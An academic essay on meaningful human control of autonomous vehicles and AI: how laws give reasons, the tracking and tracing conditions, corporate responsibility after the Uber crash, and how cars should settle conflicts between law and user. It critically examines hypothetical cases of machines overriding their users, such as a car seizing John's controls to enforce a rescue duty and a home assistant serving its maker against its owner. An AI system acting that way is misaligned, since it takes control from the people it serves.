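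That would be the most promising route to premise 5, but Enoch is not sure that modern law, being bureaucratic and impersonal, can give reasons this way. It could do so only if the legislature were capable of such complex intentions. Customary law without an intentional author could only trigger reasons. Enoch treats even requests as a special kind of triggering. If a complete stranger asks you to read her draft, she may not give you a reason to do it, however clear her intention. So a state's intention would not be enough without a prior reason to do what that state asks. This route also does not help with the forgotten sign, because by Saturday nobody is asking drivers for anything.

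Some critics reject the triggering account altogether, arguing that it cannot properly distinguish requests from threats. In *Reasons in Action v Triggering-Reasons*, Rodriguez-Blanco thinks the central problem is how something outside a person, such as a legal rule, can become part of that person and guide a complex action over time. A price rise may explain why a shopper leaves the milk on the shelf, but a trigger may not be enough to explain how a driver follows a speed limit along a whole street.

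### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz gave laws a stronger role in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). He introduced exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. If a rule is an exclusionary reason as well as a reason to do what it requires, we shouldn't simply weigh it alongside other considerations, because it rules some of them out.

He later explained when a directive can have this force. In Gur's account of the theory, a person has legitimate authority over you if you would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following that person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Authority is therefore a service to the people under it. Raz's example is an arbitrator, who decides a dispute by weighing the considerations that apply to the two parties. If they kept weighing those considerations themselves after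 she had decided, they would defeat the purpose of having an arbitrator.

During the roadworks, the 30 km/h sign is a good example. A driver who sees nobody on the street should not treat its emptiness as a reason to speed up, because the contractors know more than she does. On Saturday, whether the sign has authority depends on how good the alternative is. A human driver often cannot tell finished work from work that has stopped for the weekend, so she will probably do best by following all temporary signs. A car with a reliable live feed from the contractors might do better by following the feed. Under Raz's test, the sign would then have authority over the human driver but not over that car.

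Gur objects to this patchiness, because governments need to regulate people more widely and uniformly than Raz's test allows. He also thinks exclusion is too strong. An excluded reason is not supposed to affect the decision, however weighty it is, and obeying a legitimate authority may sometimes lead to something seriously immoral. Raz can reply that a directive excludes only some reasons. A speed limit might exclude a driver's own opinion about safe speeds without excluding the fact that her passenger is bleeding to death. This answers the second objection in easy cases, but a programmer would still need to know in advance which reasons the limit excludes.

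In Raz's theory, a state's wishes count only if its directives help people do what they already had reason to do. A directive is not worth following merely because an institution wanted people to follow it.

### Without a duty to obey

Philosophical anarchists deny that people have a general moral duty to obey the law just because it is the law. Robert Paul Wolff argued in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that a state's claim to authority conflicts with each person's duty to decide for herself what to do. A. John Simmons argued that none of the usual grounds for a duty to obey, such as consent and fair play, binds most citizens. On either view, people can still have good reasons to do much of what the law requires. An anarchist's car would slow down on Saturday for the child or the slower traffic, but not for the sign itself.

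This is almost exactly what Enoch's view implies, and some philosophers suspect that anyone who thinks laws merely trigger existing reasons is already close to anarchism. The view can avoid this conclusion if people have a prior reason to go along with the decisions of a fair legislature, because any law it passed would then trigger that reason. But anarchists dispute that people have such a reason.

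Gur offers a different way to take law seriously without a duty to obey each rule. He imagines a driver at a red light who can see nobody else for miles. She seems to have no reason to wait. But a reasonably just and well-functioning legal system gives people a reason to acquire a settled disposition to obey, and someone with that disposition will wait. Unlike an exclusionary reason, the disposition can give way to strong opposing reasons.

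He is writing about people, but the idea applies fairly well to cars. A manufacturer must choose one policy for thousands of streets it will never see. Cars that judged every sign on its merits would sometimes misjudge a street where people were still working. If cars obeyed posted signs by default, with exceptions for emergencies, they would drive at 30 even at three in the morning. On a street 600 metres long, the passenger would lose about half a minute. That delay is small compared with the benefit of a reliable policy, so the manufacturer has a reason to adopt the policy even though the sign itself gives the car no reason to slow down.

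### If everyone has the same reason

Veluwenkamp's other argument concerns responsibility and depends on Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. If you have a reason to visit a woman because she is *your* mother, the reason is agent-relative, since it refers to you. If the reason is that the visit would produce happiness, it is agent-neutral, and anybody could have it. According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Many of its opponents disagree and think, for example, that each person has a reason not to steal, even if by stealing she could prevent several thefts by others.

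The argument runs as follows:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in attributing that responsibility.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this role.

It follows that the theory, as its proponents present it, is incompatible with any moral view on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

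He supports the first premise by separating two worries about autonomous systems. One is that no appropriate person is responsible for the harm, and the other is that someone is responsible but we can't find out who, perhaps because many people built the system or its algorithms are opaque. He thinks a theory of meaningful human control must deal with both to answer Robert Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons, which holds that a just war requires us to be able to hold someone responsible for deaths. Suppose a drone counted as under control whenever it chose the option with the fewest casualties. If it then killed someone unjustly, this definition would not help us find the person responsible.

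For the second premise, he relies on the writings of the theory's supporters. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio expect designers to learn who controls a system by identifying whose reasons it responds to. Calvert and colleagues wrote that truck drivers are "fully responsible" for what their vehicle does to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions. Veluwenkamp sees the appeal of this idea because it can connect a person with an outcome she did not directly cause. For example, a ministry official could share control of a car she has never seen.

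The roadworks example illustrates the third premise. On Thursday, a worker is standing behind a digger, and the danger to him is a reason for the car to slow down. If all reasons are agent-neutral, it is equally a reason for the passenger, the designer, the contractors and the traffic authority. Whether the car responds to this shared reason by slowing down or fails to respond and hits the worker, we can't pick out a reason that belongs to the state and not to the driver. Motivating reasons would not cause this problem, because they are beliefs and desires, which always belong to someone.

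A utilitarian might object that these people differ in what they can do about the danger. The contractors could have put up a barrier, and the authority could have closed the street. These differences in ability surely matter to responsibility, but we would find them by asking who could have done what, not whose reasons the car tracked. So the objection doesn't refute the third premise.

The argument applies only to those who think that *all* reasons are agent-neutral. Someone who also accepts agent-relative reasons can avoid its conclusion, but this may not help much with traffic law. The main reasons for speed limits and stop signs are road users' lives and time, which look agent-neutral even to people who think that promises and family ties create agent-relative reasons. A state may also have special obligations to its own citizens or employees, but the reasons for a car to slow down for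 a worker are usually ones that anyone would share.

### Three ways out

Supporters of the theory could deny that reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp considers this a drawback, because a theory about machine design would then depend on rejecting many versions of consequentialism, which many non-philosophers also accept in some form. He suspects that some people in the debate wouldn't notice the drawback, since they already write as if reasons were agent-relative.

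They could also return to motivating reasons. This would suit premise 5 best, because a state's intention, if it has one, belongs to that state whatever the true moral theory is. But the example of the addict shows that the usual accounts of individual responsibility would then no longer make the theory plausible. Its supporters would have to explain why responding to people's intentions, good or bad, is the kind of control that matters.

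Veluwenkamp prefers to give up the second premise of his argument. Tracking would then require only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, whoever's reasons they are, and the tracing condition alone would determine who is responsible. Suppose the car ignores the temporary sign on Thursday and hits the worker. It has failed at tracking, but this doesn't tell us whom to blame. To decide that, we look for a person who understood how the car handled temporary signs and appreciated their own responsibility for it, perhaps the engineer who approved the software. If there is no such person, there is a responsibility gap, even if the car usually tracks the state's reasons.

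This solution avoids having to decide which reasons belong to a state, but it makes the tracking condition look less like a condition of *control*. A machine that responded perfectly to every normative reason would satisfy the condition even if no human had any influence over what the machine did. Kozlovski already describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act as they should. On Veluwenkamp's preferred version, a law can count towards tracking whenever there is good reason to follow it, even if it isn't the reason of a state or of anyone else in particular, so the word "human" adds very little to the condition.

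## Must the reasons be those of individual people?

Veluwenkamp could almost drop the word "human" from the tracking condition, but most writers on meaningful human control keep it, so they need to decide whether an institution's reasons count as human. Suppose a traffic authority has its own good reason for wanting cars to stop at a junction, and its stop sign expresses that reason. The argument for counting norms still depends on premise 6, that reasons like the authority's are human. The objection is that a traffic authority is not a human being, so its reasons are not human.

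Nobody seems to have pressed this objection at length in print. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio anticipated it but replied only that norms reflect somebody's intentions. Umbrello repeats the objection in half a sentence and accepts their reply. Veluwenkamp makes a related criticism. He doubts that tracking can show whose reasons a system responds to, but this would be a problem even if every candidate were an individual. Ludwig and Miller deny that institutions are agents in their own right, but they argue mainly against theories of group agency. A critic therefore has to build the strongest version of the objection from the theory's own commitments about wording, control and responsibility.

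### What the word "human" excludes

When Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write of "human agents" in their discussion of tracking, they probably mean individuals, not institutions such as ministries. A defender of institutions might infer that the phrase is broader than "human persons", which they use when they define tracing. But that definition, only one page later, also requires "at least one human agent" who understands the system, and both phrases refer to individuals there.

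Later writers also mostly use individual wording. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on how to build AI systems that meet the theory's conditions, compares tracking to a thermometer. A system's performance should vary with the reasons of "the relevant person or persons", as the mercury varies with the temperature of a room. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, lists respecting regulations among the moral reasons of relevant humans such as the driver. On that approach, a regulation counts because a driver respects it, so no ministry needs to have a reason. The drawback is that the law's influence then depends on the driver. The football fan is willing to roll past the stop sign, so respect for the law is not one of her reasons, at least not a motivating one, and her car could not track it.

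One reply is that "human" excludes machines but not institutions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to explain a principle from the weapons debate, that "humans not computers and their algorithms" should remain in control. The principle does not mention armies or governments. An army commander who orders a strike usually does so for the army's reasons and may have no personal interest in the target. If an institution's reasons could never count, most military action before autonomous weapons would have lacked human control.

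The objector can answer that the commander makes the army's reason her own when she acts on it, so a human being does have the reason. This is a good answer for commanders, but it is harder to apply to a car at a stop sign, because neither the passenger nor the official who ordered the sign acts on the authority's reason when the car stops. The best candidate for someone who does is probably the engineer who programmed the car to obey signs.

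Christian List, who with Pettit worked out the conditions for group agency, makes the reply about machines harder to defend. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he describes both organised groups and AI systems as non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the social world. If he is right, companies and machines belong in the same category, and the word "human" excludes both.

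Defenders of the institutional reading can't easily reject this comparison, because the car's software passes the same functional test of agency as a company. Pointing out that companies consist of people isn't enough to distinguish the two, since a traffic jam also consists of people and we wouldn't call its effects a response to human reasons. A more promising reply is that a company's reasons come from its members' reasons, but defenders would then need to explain how this happens and whether it always does.

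On balance, the wording supports the objection, but not enough to settle the matter. Supporters of the theory could revise the definition if including institutions did not undermine its purpose.

### A device that nobody can steer

Part of that purpose is to keep people in control. Umbrello imagines that Mary finds on her credit card bill that her home assistant has bought three times as much broccoli as she normally buys. He suggests that the explanation may be harmless, such as that she had been eating broccoli more often or had logged a new diet in her fitness app. In either case, the assistant was responding to her own reasons.

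Suppose instead that the manufacturer has a contract to sell a supermarket's surplus vegetables, and its policy is to have the assistant order as much as each household will accept without complaining. The assistant follows this policy exactly and would order less if the policy changed, but Mary cannot change the setting. An engineer at the company understands how the ordering works and knows that customers may blame him for it, which satisfies the tracing condition. If the company's policy counts as a human reason, the assistant seems to satisfy the tracking condition too.

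Several statements of the theory allow this result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system may be under meaningful human control without always tracking its operator's reasons, provided it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people along the chain. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the theory to scientific research, treats it as enough for both conditions to hold for some of the many people involved. Umbrello thinks that users who cannot see why a device acts as it does lack meaningful control over it, but that a designer or help-desk worker may still have it.

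These writers had individual people in mind. If companies count too, perhaps no individual can steer the assistant. The engineer may have no say over the policy, the help-desk staff may only be able to explain it, and every director may dislike it.

A defender can reply that institutions transmit people's reasons, and that people can share control of the assistant even though no individual can steer it alone. A bank vault that needs two keys is under human control, although neither keyholder can open it without the other. Similarly, the directors can change the policy together at their next meeting.

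This reply works even for the three employees who gave up their pay rise for a safety measure that none of them wanted. Each criterion had the support of only two of them, so the group would have dropped the measure if either of the two who thought the danger serious had changed her mind. The decision depended on individual people's judgements about the danger, the measure's effectiveness and the cost, though not on whether they wanted the measure. If tracking is about reasons and not wants, a system arguably ought to respond to these judgements.

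However, an institution's policy doesn't always reflect its members' reasons. We can check by applying the tracking condition to the institution as we would to a machine: would its policy change if the relevant people's reasons changed? A manufacturer that reviews its ordering policy every year will probably meet this condition. One whose sales and software departments each think the other is responsible for the policy probably won't, even though the policy is still the company's official one.

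The reply fails more clearly if the directors let a computer program write the policy. Suppose they resolve that the assistant will order whatever a profit-maximising program recommends, and never discuss the matter again. The company still wants profit, it adopted the policy by its usual procedure, and its staff knowingly carry it out. The policy could still express the company's own reason under the functional test of agency. But the assistant responds mainly to a program, and the directors' judgements about how much food people should buy make no difference. Counting this as human control gives up the contrast with machines that was supposed to justify including companies.

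The idea of transmission therefore supports counting an institution's reasons only as long as the institution passes on the reasons of people. This is closer to the individual reading than to the institutional one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow any number of "system levels, models, software, or devices" between a person and the final effect, and an institution could be one more such level. Its reasons would then be human because they came from people, whether or not the institution also had a mind of its own.

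Another reply is that the assistant must track Mary's reasons as well as the company's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that vehicles should respond to some of their drivers' distal reasons as well as to the reasons of others in society. A similar rule for home assistants would exclude the broccoli policy. The 2018 definition requires only that the system track the relevant reasons, so somebody has to decide whether Mary's are relevant. That decision is easy here because the assistant is spending her money.

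The same reply would apply if the manufacturer were a single inventor. Suppose he programs every assistant to order surplus broccoli because he loves farmers. His reason is human, but Mary has just as much to complain about. A device that serves only its maker is therefore objectionable whether the maker is a company or a person. This makes the control objection much weaker, leaving it to apply only to institutions whose policies have stopped responding to the people in them.

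### Can a state be responsible?

The objection is strongest on responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that only humans can be held responsible for a technical system's mistakes. Veluwenkamp defines meaningful human control as the kind of control that makes the agent who has it morally responsible. If both are right, the following argument is valid:

1. An agent has meaningful human control over a system only if its control makes it morally responsible for what the system does.
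2. Only humans can be morally responsible for what a technical system does.
3. A state is not a human.
4. So a state cannot have meaningful human control over a system.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that a state can have meaningful human control, so they reject the conclusion. They could reject the first premise by treating control and responsibility separately, but they introduced the concept of meaningful human control partly to prevent responsibility gaps. They could more easily weaken the second premise so that it excludes only machines.

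Anyone who counts laws and social norms as the reasons of companies and states would need to show that these institutions can be held responsible. List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and controls which one it takes. A carmaker's board that must decide whether to add a safeguard can meet these conditions. It has test data about the risk, it can discuss whether the risk is acceptable, and its staff will carry out its decision. Drivers in a society don't meet the conditions as a group, because they have no way to form a collective judgement about their options.

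In his 2021 paper, List extends this line of thought to machines, tentatively defending the view that AI systems could, under certain conditions, be responsible moral agents. He also suggests that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability for what they do. So if Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used his account to show that states can be responsible, they would probably have to accept that a sufficiently sophisticated car could be too. They could still deny that present cars are responsible, but not on the ground that only humans can be.

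Critics of corporate responsibility think blaming a company leaves out something important, because a company does not feel guilt and its shareholders or customers usually pay its fines. These are good reasons to be careful about punishing companies, but they don't show that a company can't owe anyone an explanation or compensation, which may be what the victims of a crash want most.

### The Uber crash

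Kozlovski uses the death of Elaine Herzberg to show that many parties might be responsible for a single crash. An Uber test car hit her on the night of 18 March 2018 as she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Once the software recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid violent stops for false alarms. A few months before the crash, the company had also reduced the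 crew of its test cars from two people to one. Police found that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show.

The candidates on Kozlovski's list fared very differently.

- **The company.** Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". No criminal court therefore ruled on the company's conduct.
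- **The safety driver.** A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.
- **The designers and engineers.** Prosecutors charged none of them.
- **The legislators.** Prosecutors charged no public official either. Arizona had in fact opened its roads to such tests through an executive order from its governor, not through a vote of the legislature.

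The Safety Board, which does not decide legal liability, named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers, insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

Kozlovski writes that engineers cannot satisfy the tracing condition by arbitrarily naming a safety driver as the responsible person. The driver would need suitable training, and the system would have to make it feasible for her to act on her responsibility. Blaming Vasquez was not arbitrary, because she could probably have braked if she had been watching. But she didn't choose the one-second delay or the smaller crew, and people often lose concentration when they supervise a machine and rarely have to intervene.

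The delay shows how an institution's reason can affect a machine. The car waited to brake because Uber wanted fewer unnecessary stops. Nothing suggests that Vasquez had any part in that choice, yet Vasquez was the only person a criminal court convicted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned about this sort of mismatch, writing that if the law holds people responsible without regard to the control they had, its judgements may be unfair and hard to enforce.

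The case doesn't show that companies cannot be responsible. Polk examined whether Uber had committed a crime, which makes sense only if a corporation can commit one, and her conclusion covered only this case. The settlement shows that a company can pay for a harm, although it doesn't show that Uber was morally to blame. Perhaps particular managers were to blame, but prosecutors could not prove it or what the managers did was not a crime.

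### When a company is to blame and nobody in it is

An older case suggests that a company can be at fault even when it is hard to find a guilty individual. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the judge directed the jury to acquit it because English law required proof that some sufficiently senior person was personally guilty. Pettit discusses the disaster in "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007) and argues that if we hold only individuals responsible for a harm, we will sometimes find too little responsibility for it.

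Philosophers call this a collective responsibility gap. David Copp argues that a group can be blameworthy even when none of its members is. Suppose the carmaker's three directors each make a careful and reasonable judgement about the evidence for a safeguard, but their votes lead the company to reject it, and a cyclist dies as a result. It may be wrong to blame any of the directors, but the company had all the information it needed to prevent the death, and on Copp's view we could blame the company.

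Veluwenkamp names Ludwig and Miller among those who deny that collective responsibility gaps exist. An individualist can say that the directors should have noticed that their procedure was producing a dangerous result, or that whoever designed the procedure was careless. If nobody was careless, the death may have been an accident for which no one is to blame. This is plausible for a single unlucky vote, but less so for the ferry company, where the same kind of carelessness appeared at every level and each person's share may have been small.

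Stephanie Collins's *Collective Responsibility Gaps* (2019) examines which kinds of collective can bear which kinds of responsibility. The answer could well differ between a ferry company, a state and the drivers of a town, so Mecacci and Santoni de Sio cannot settle the matter for all "supraindividual agents" at once. Their theory also faces a difficulty whichever side is right. If Copp is right, a company can itself be responsible, but the tracing condition leaves this out because it traces responsibility only to human persons. If Ludwig and Miller are right, only individuals are ever responsible, and we learn little about which of them to blame from the fact that a car tracked a company's reason.

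British law has moved towards Copp's position. Since the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a court can convict a company of causing a death through a gross failure in how its senior managers organised its work, without first finding any individual manager guilty. The Act shows that a legal system can hold a company responsible for a death in a practical and fairly precise way, although legal liability doesn't prove moral responsibility.

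### Four gaps and a different kind of gap

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's remark about humans is easier to assess alongside their later, more detailed account of responsibility. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), they argue that the responsibility gap is at least four connected problems with different causes, some technical and some organisational or legal.

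A *culpability gap* exists when nobody deserves blame for a wrongful harm. In a *moral accountability gap*, people can no longer understand what they are doing with a system or explain it to each other. In a *public accountability gap*, citizens cannot get an explanation of what public bodies do. An *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who design or use a system are not aware enough of their duties, or not able or motivated enough to fulfil them.

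Institutions can help more with some of these problems than with others. They are very useful for public accountability. If Arizona's transport department had kept its records, it could explain why it let Uber test cars on public roads even if every official involved had since left. Whether an institution can fill a culpability gap depends on whether Copp or the individualists are right. Active responsibility needs people who notice a danger and act on it. Uber could create a safety post, give its holder the power to stop tests and train her well, but she would still have to use that power. The claim that only humans can be held responsible is therefore doubtful in general, but something close to it is true of active responsibility.

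In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that the debate has concentrated on the wrong problem, because responsibility gaps don't exist. In their view, some of the harms that autonomous machines cause are blameless, and for the others we can indirectly blame the designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real danger is a control gap, which exists when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had used the term more narrowly, for a car that neither responds to its driver's plans nor lets her carry them out herself.

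Uber's test car had a control gap in the broader sense because it was too dangerous to drive at night among people who might cross anywhere. We can judge this without deciding whether Uber has a mind or whether its reasons are human, which is an advantage for anyone who mainly wants safer roads. The objection about institutions also becomes less urgent, because a traffic law can help close a control gap just by making cars safer.

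This approach still leaves open who is in control. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's list of whom to blame includes manufacturers and regulators, which are usually organisations, so it brings back the dispute about collective responsibility. Veluwenkamp also wrote in his earlier paper that even without responsibility gaps, we would need meaningful human control to ensure that the *correct* human agent has the kind of control that responsibility requires. Anyone who accepts this still has to say which humans are the correct ones when a car obeys a state.

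### Does tracing repair the problem?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio might answer that the tracing condition already requires at least one human being to understand the car and accept responsibility for it. As long as someone does, the car could satisfy the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of an institution such as a state.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think a good institution can replace a person who understands the system. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that autonomous weapons would remain under sufficient control if commanders followed proper targeting procedures, such as those of NATO. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed that rules and procedures are necessary, but doubted that following them is enough. The former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon listed what a general would need to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, its ability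 to comply with the law in that place, and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. A general can follow every official step without really understanding these things, in which case the tracing condition is not met.

Tracing can therefore ensure that a human being is responsible, but that person may have no connection to the reason the car tracked. Suppose the law requires cars to obey every posted sign. A council puts up a sign that sends traffic the wrong way down a narrow street, and a car follows it and hits somebody. The engineer who programmed the car understands and accepts responsibility for it, so tracing succeeds. But the law required the engineer to make the car obey signs, and the reason for turning into the street was the council's.

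Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a more extreme case of this kind, which the philosopher Frances Kamm also discusses. A captain tells a visitor called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to have all the prisoners shot if Jim refuses. Kamm concludes that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the choice. If the engineer is like Jim, responsibility for the wrong turn traces back to the council. Responsibility must trace back to a human person, so somebody must then find the official who put up the sign or failed to check it.

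That official may not satisfy the tracing condition either, because she may not know how the cars work. An engineer may know that the car's cameras miss signs partly hidden by leaves, but assume that councils keep their signs clear. The official knows she is responsible for the signs, but believes the cars can read all of them. Neither of them, then, both understands the car and is responsible for the sign, much as in the earlier case of the manufacturer and the passenger who accepted its terms.

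Under the 2018 definition, the council and the carmaker could not satisfy the condition together, because one person must have both kinds of understanding. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's wording is slightly looser. They say that tracing fails when the two kinds of understanding do not belong to "the same (group of) persons", which suggests that a group could have them jointly. This would be reasonable for a small team that shares what it knows. But the engineer and the official should not count as such a group if they have never spoken, since neither would be able to prevent the crash.

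### Reasons that come with a job

If institutions matter because they carry people's reasons, and tracing needs a person, it would help to find people who have an institution's reasons as their own. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer an account of such people in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They discuss AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their main example is the head of a research group who lets such an agent handle her correspondence. She cannot check every message, so she gives it a "normative agenda" in advance, which sets out the agent's aims and limits, the considerations it should weigh and when it must ask her.

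Much of the agenda comes from her roles. Her university's rule that unpublished work is confidential applies to her as a member, whether or not she cares about it. As a supervisor, she has a commitment to her students. Suppose the agent declines meetings one at a time, each for a sensible reason, but turns students down most often because they tend to ask at short notice. The agent is then failing to track her commitment to her students, which is one of her reasons even if she never thought to mention it.

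Baum and colleagues use this to answer Veluwenkamp's worry that moral reasons may belong to everyone equally. Even if the confidentiality rule rests on reasons that any moral agent has, it enters the agenda because of *her* position. The agent is therefore tracking her reason, and she is the person to hold responsible. They add that she must answer for what the agent does even when she is not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions.

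Their account also helps with the stop sign whose author has retired. Whatever the successor thinks of the sign, her job gives her a reason to maintain it and to want cars to obey it while it is legally in force. Her own successor will have the same reason. A car that stops at the sign can therefore respond to a human reason that outlasts any particular human, even if the traffic authority has no mind. This is probably the best reply to the objection, although it works by turning the institution's reason into an individual's.

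A role gives someone a normative reason only if the institution deserves some support. An official whose job is to make cars report passengers of a certain religion has no good reason to do it well. A role also doesn't ensure that its holder understands the machine, so the official with the leafy sign would still fail the tracing condition.

Baum and colleagues accept that their answer works only where there is a person whose role-based reasons the system tracks. In their example, a research leader instructs the agent herself, but no traffic official instructs the football fan's car. The closest equivalent is the carmaker's engineer, whose job includes making sure the car is lawful. It is harder to find such a person for the custom of letting one car in from the side road, because no official maintains the custom and it is unlikely to appear in the engineer's job description unless the company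 puts it there.

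## What should the machine do when a norm and its user disagree?

The football fan wants her car to roll past the stop sign, and the law requires it to stop. If laws count as reasons alongside her own, designers need a way to decide which reason wins. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple procedure that uses the proximity scale, their ordering of reasons from immediate intentions (proximal) to norms and values (distal). It has two rules:

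1. Allow a reason to guide the car unless a more distal one conflicts with it.
2. Among the reasons that rule 1 allows, respond to the most proximal.

The fan's wish to keep rolling conflicts with the more distal duty to obey signs, so rule 1 blocks it and the car stops. If she then asks the car to turn left, and neither the law nor her own plans conflict with that, under rule 2 the car turns. Users therefore decide whatever norms and their own plans leave open.

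### Lucy and John

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the procedure with two stories about the same accident. Lucy is driving home on a foggy night. Her car has an autopilot, but she is a little technophobic and prefers to steer. Near a dark alley, the car starts beeping, cuts the engine and swerves gently around a still-smoking wrecked car. Lucy then pulls over to see what has happened.

At first, Lucy's wish to steer doesn't conflict with her more distal plan to get home safely, so the car lets her drive. Then there is a wreck in her lane that she can't see, and her intention to keep going straight conflicts with that plan. Rule 1 blocks the intention, and the car swerves. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that a regulation against manual driving would have been more distal than Lucy's wish to steer, so the car would never have let her drive.

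John comes past at about the same time, with the autopilot driving. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he has worked late and doesn't feel like it. When the car slows down, he grabs the wheel and pushes the accelerator. The dashboard announces an emergency procedure, the steering wheel spins loose, and the pedals stop working. The car pulls over with its hazard lights on and calls the emergency services. A voice tells John to put on his safety vest, get out and help, and he does.

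John's push on the accelerator and his plan to go home both conflict with a duty to rescue accident victims, which is further out on the scale. Rule 1 blocks both, and the car responds to the duty.

The procedure treats the two drivers alike, but it is much easier to justify in Lucy's case. She steers straight ahead in order to get home, so she no longer has that reason to go straight once doing so would prevent her from getting there. John's plan to go home isn't a means to rescuing strangers. To justify overriding it, we have to appeal to the victims' need or the authority of the law, not to anything John is trying to do.

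The duty to help also belongs to John, not to his car. A law can require him to stop, and punish him if he drives on, without authorising a machine to disable his steering wheel. The procedure doesn't distinguish which reason is more important from whether the car may enforce it against the person inside.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not campaigning for cars that track the interests of accident victims, and they acknowledge that their rules favour safety over individual freedom and flexibility. Other policies could put some proximal reasons first and give users more control. They regard the choice between such policies as normative, and think reasonable people may disagree about it. But they also want their theory to give designers "some objective reference framework within which to identify and prioritize different reasons", so it is fair to ask how much knowing a reason's distance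 helps designers prioritise it.

They consider the objection that a car would need to understand reasons to notice conflicts between them. They reply that the system in the wide sense includes people, and that good design can build responses to reasons into the technology. This is probably right about John's car, which doesn't need to reflect on rescue duties at the roadside. However, somebody then has to decide in advance which reasons are more distal and which of them conflict.

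Those designers would also have to fix a small fault in rule 1. Suppose John wants to turn into a petrol station just past the wreck, where he could stop and walk back to help. The detour conflicts with his plan to be home by eleven, but the duty to rescue has already overridden that plan. Taken literally, rule 1 still forbids the detour because it conflicts with a more distal reason, even though the car will no longer act on that reason. Designers could avoid this by starting from the most distal reason and discarding each overridden reason before comparing the rest.

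### A solid line and a slow cyclist

Suryana studied a more ordinary conflict by interviewing 18 experts on automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The experts watched a video in which an automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting. At its current speed, the car will arrive on time in 20 minutes. It comes up behind a cyclist riding at half that speed. Solid double yellow lines prohibit crossing into the opposite lane, which is currently empty, and the car detects no safe passing zone ahead.

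Under the two rules, the car stays behind the cyclist. The passenger's wish to pass conflicts with the more distal prohibition, as does her plan to be on time if that requires passing. She arrives five minutes late if the car is stuck for a quarter of the remaining distance, and twenty minutes late if it is stuck all the way.

Only one expert, the only specialist in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, said that the car *should* stay behind the bicycle. Several others thought it should overtake despite the line, arguing that a car crawling behind a bicycle holds up traffic, frustrates other drivers and makes the cyclist nervous.

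Suryana also asked the experts whose intentions should matter most. The passenger wanted to reach the office on time, the cyclist wanted a safe distance from the car, and the road policy-maker wanted both of them to keep to their lanes for everyone's safety. One expert refused to rank them, saying that legal and safety obligations should decide. The other 17 answered as follows.

| Whose intention? | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
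|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Road policy-maker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The experts' ranking does not follow the proximity scale. The policy-maker's reason is the most distal of the three, but more experts put it last than first. The cyclist's wish for space is very proximal, since it concerns where the car is right now, and most experts put it first because cyclists are vulnerable.

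A defender of the scale could plausibly say that the cyclist's wish stands for a general value, the protection of vulnerable people, and that values are the most distal reasons. But this doesn't settle what the car should do, because the experts appealed to safety on both sides. One expected the car to stay behind to avoid a risky manoeuvre, and another wanted it to pass because disrupted traffic is dangerous.

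The study included few experts, mostly from the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. The wording may also have affected the result, since punctuality sounds trivial next to "everyone's safety". Still, the study is useful evidence that informed people do not automatically prioritize the reason furthest from the action.

Suryana derives a principle from the interviews. The car should put the safety of the most vulnerable road users first and obey the law by default. It may depart from the law, within narrow limits and only if it can do so safely, when strict obedience would endanger vulnerable people or harm wider public interests. The convenience of the people in the car doesn't justify a departure. This principle doesn't order reasons by distance. Under it, the meeting doesn't justify crossing the line, but a cyclist's distress at having a car close behind for several minutes might.

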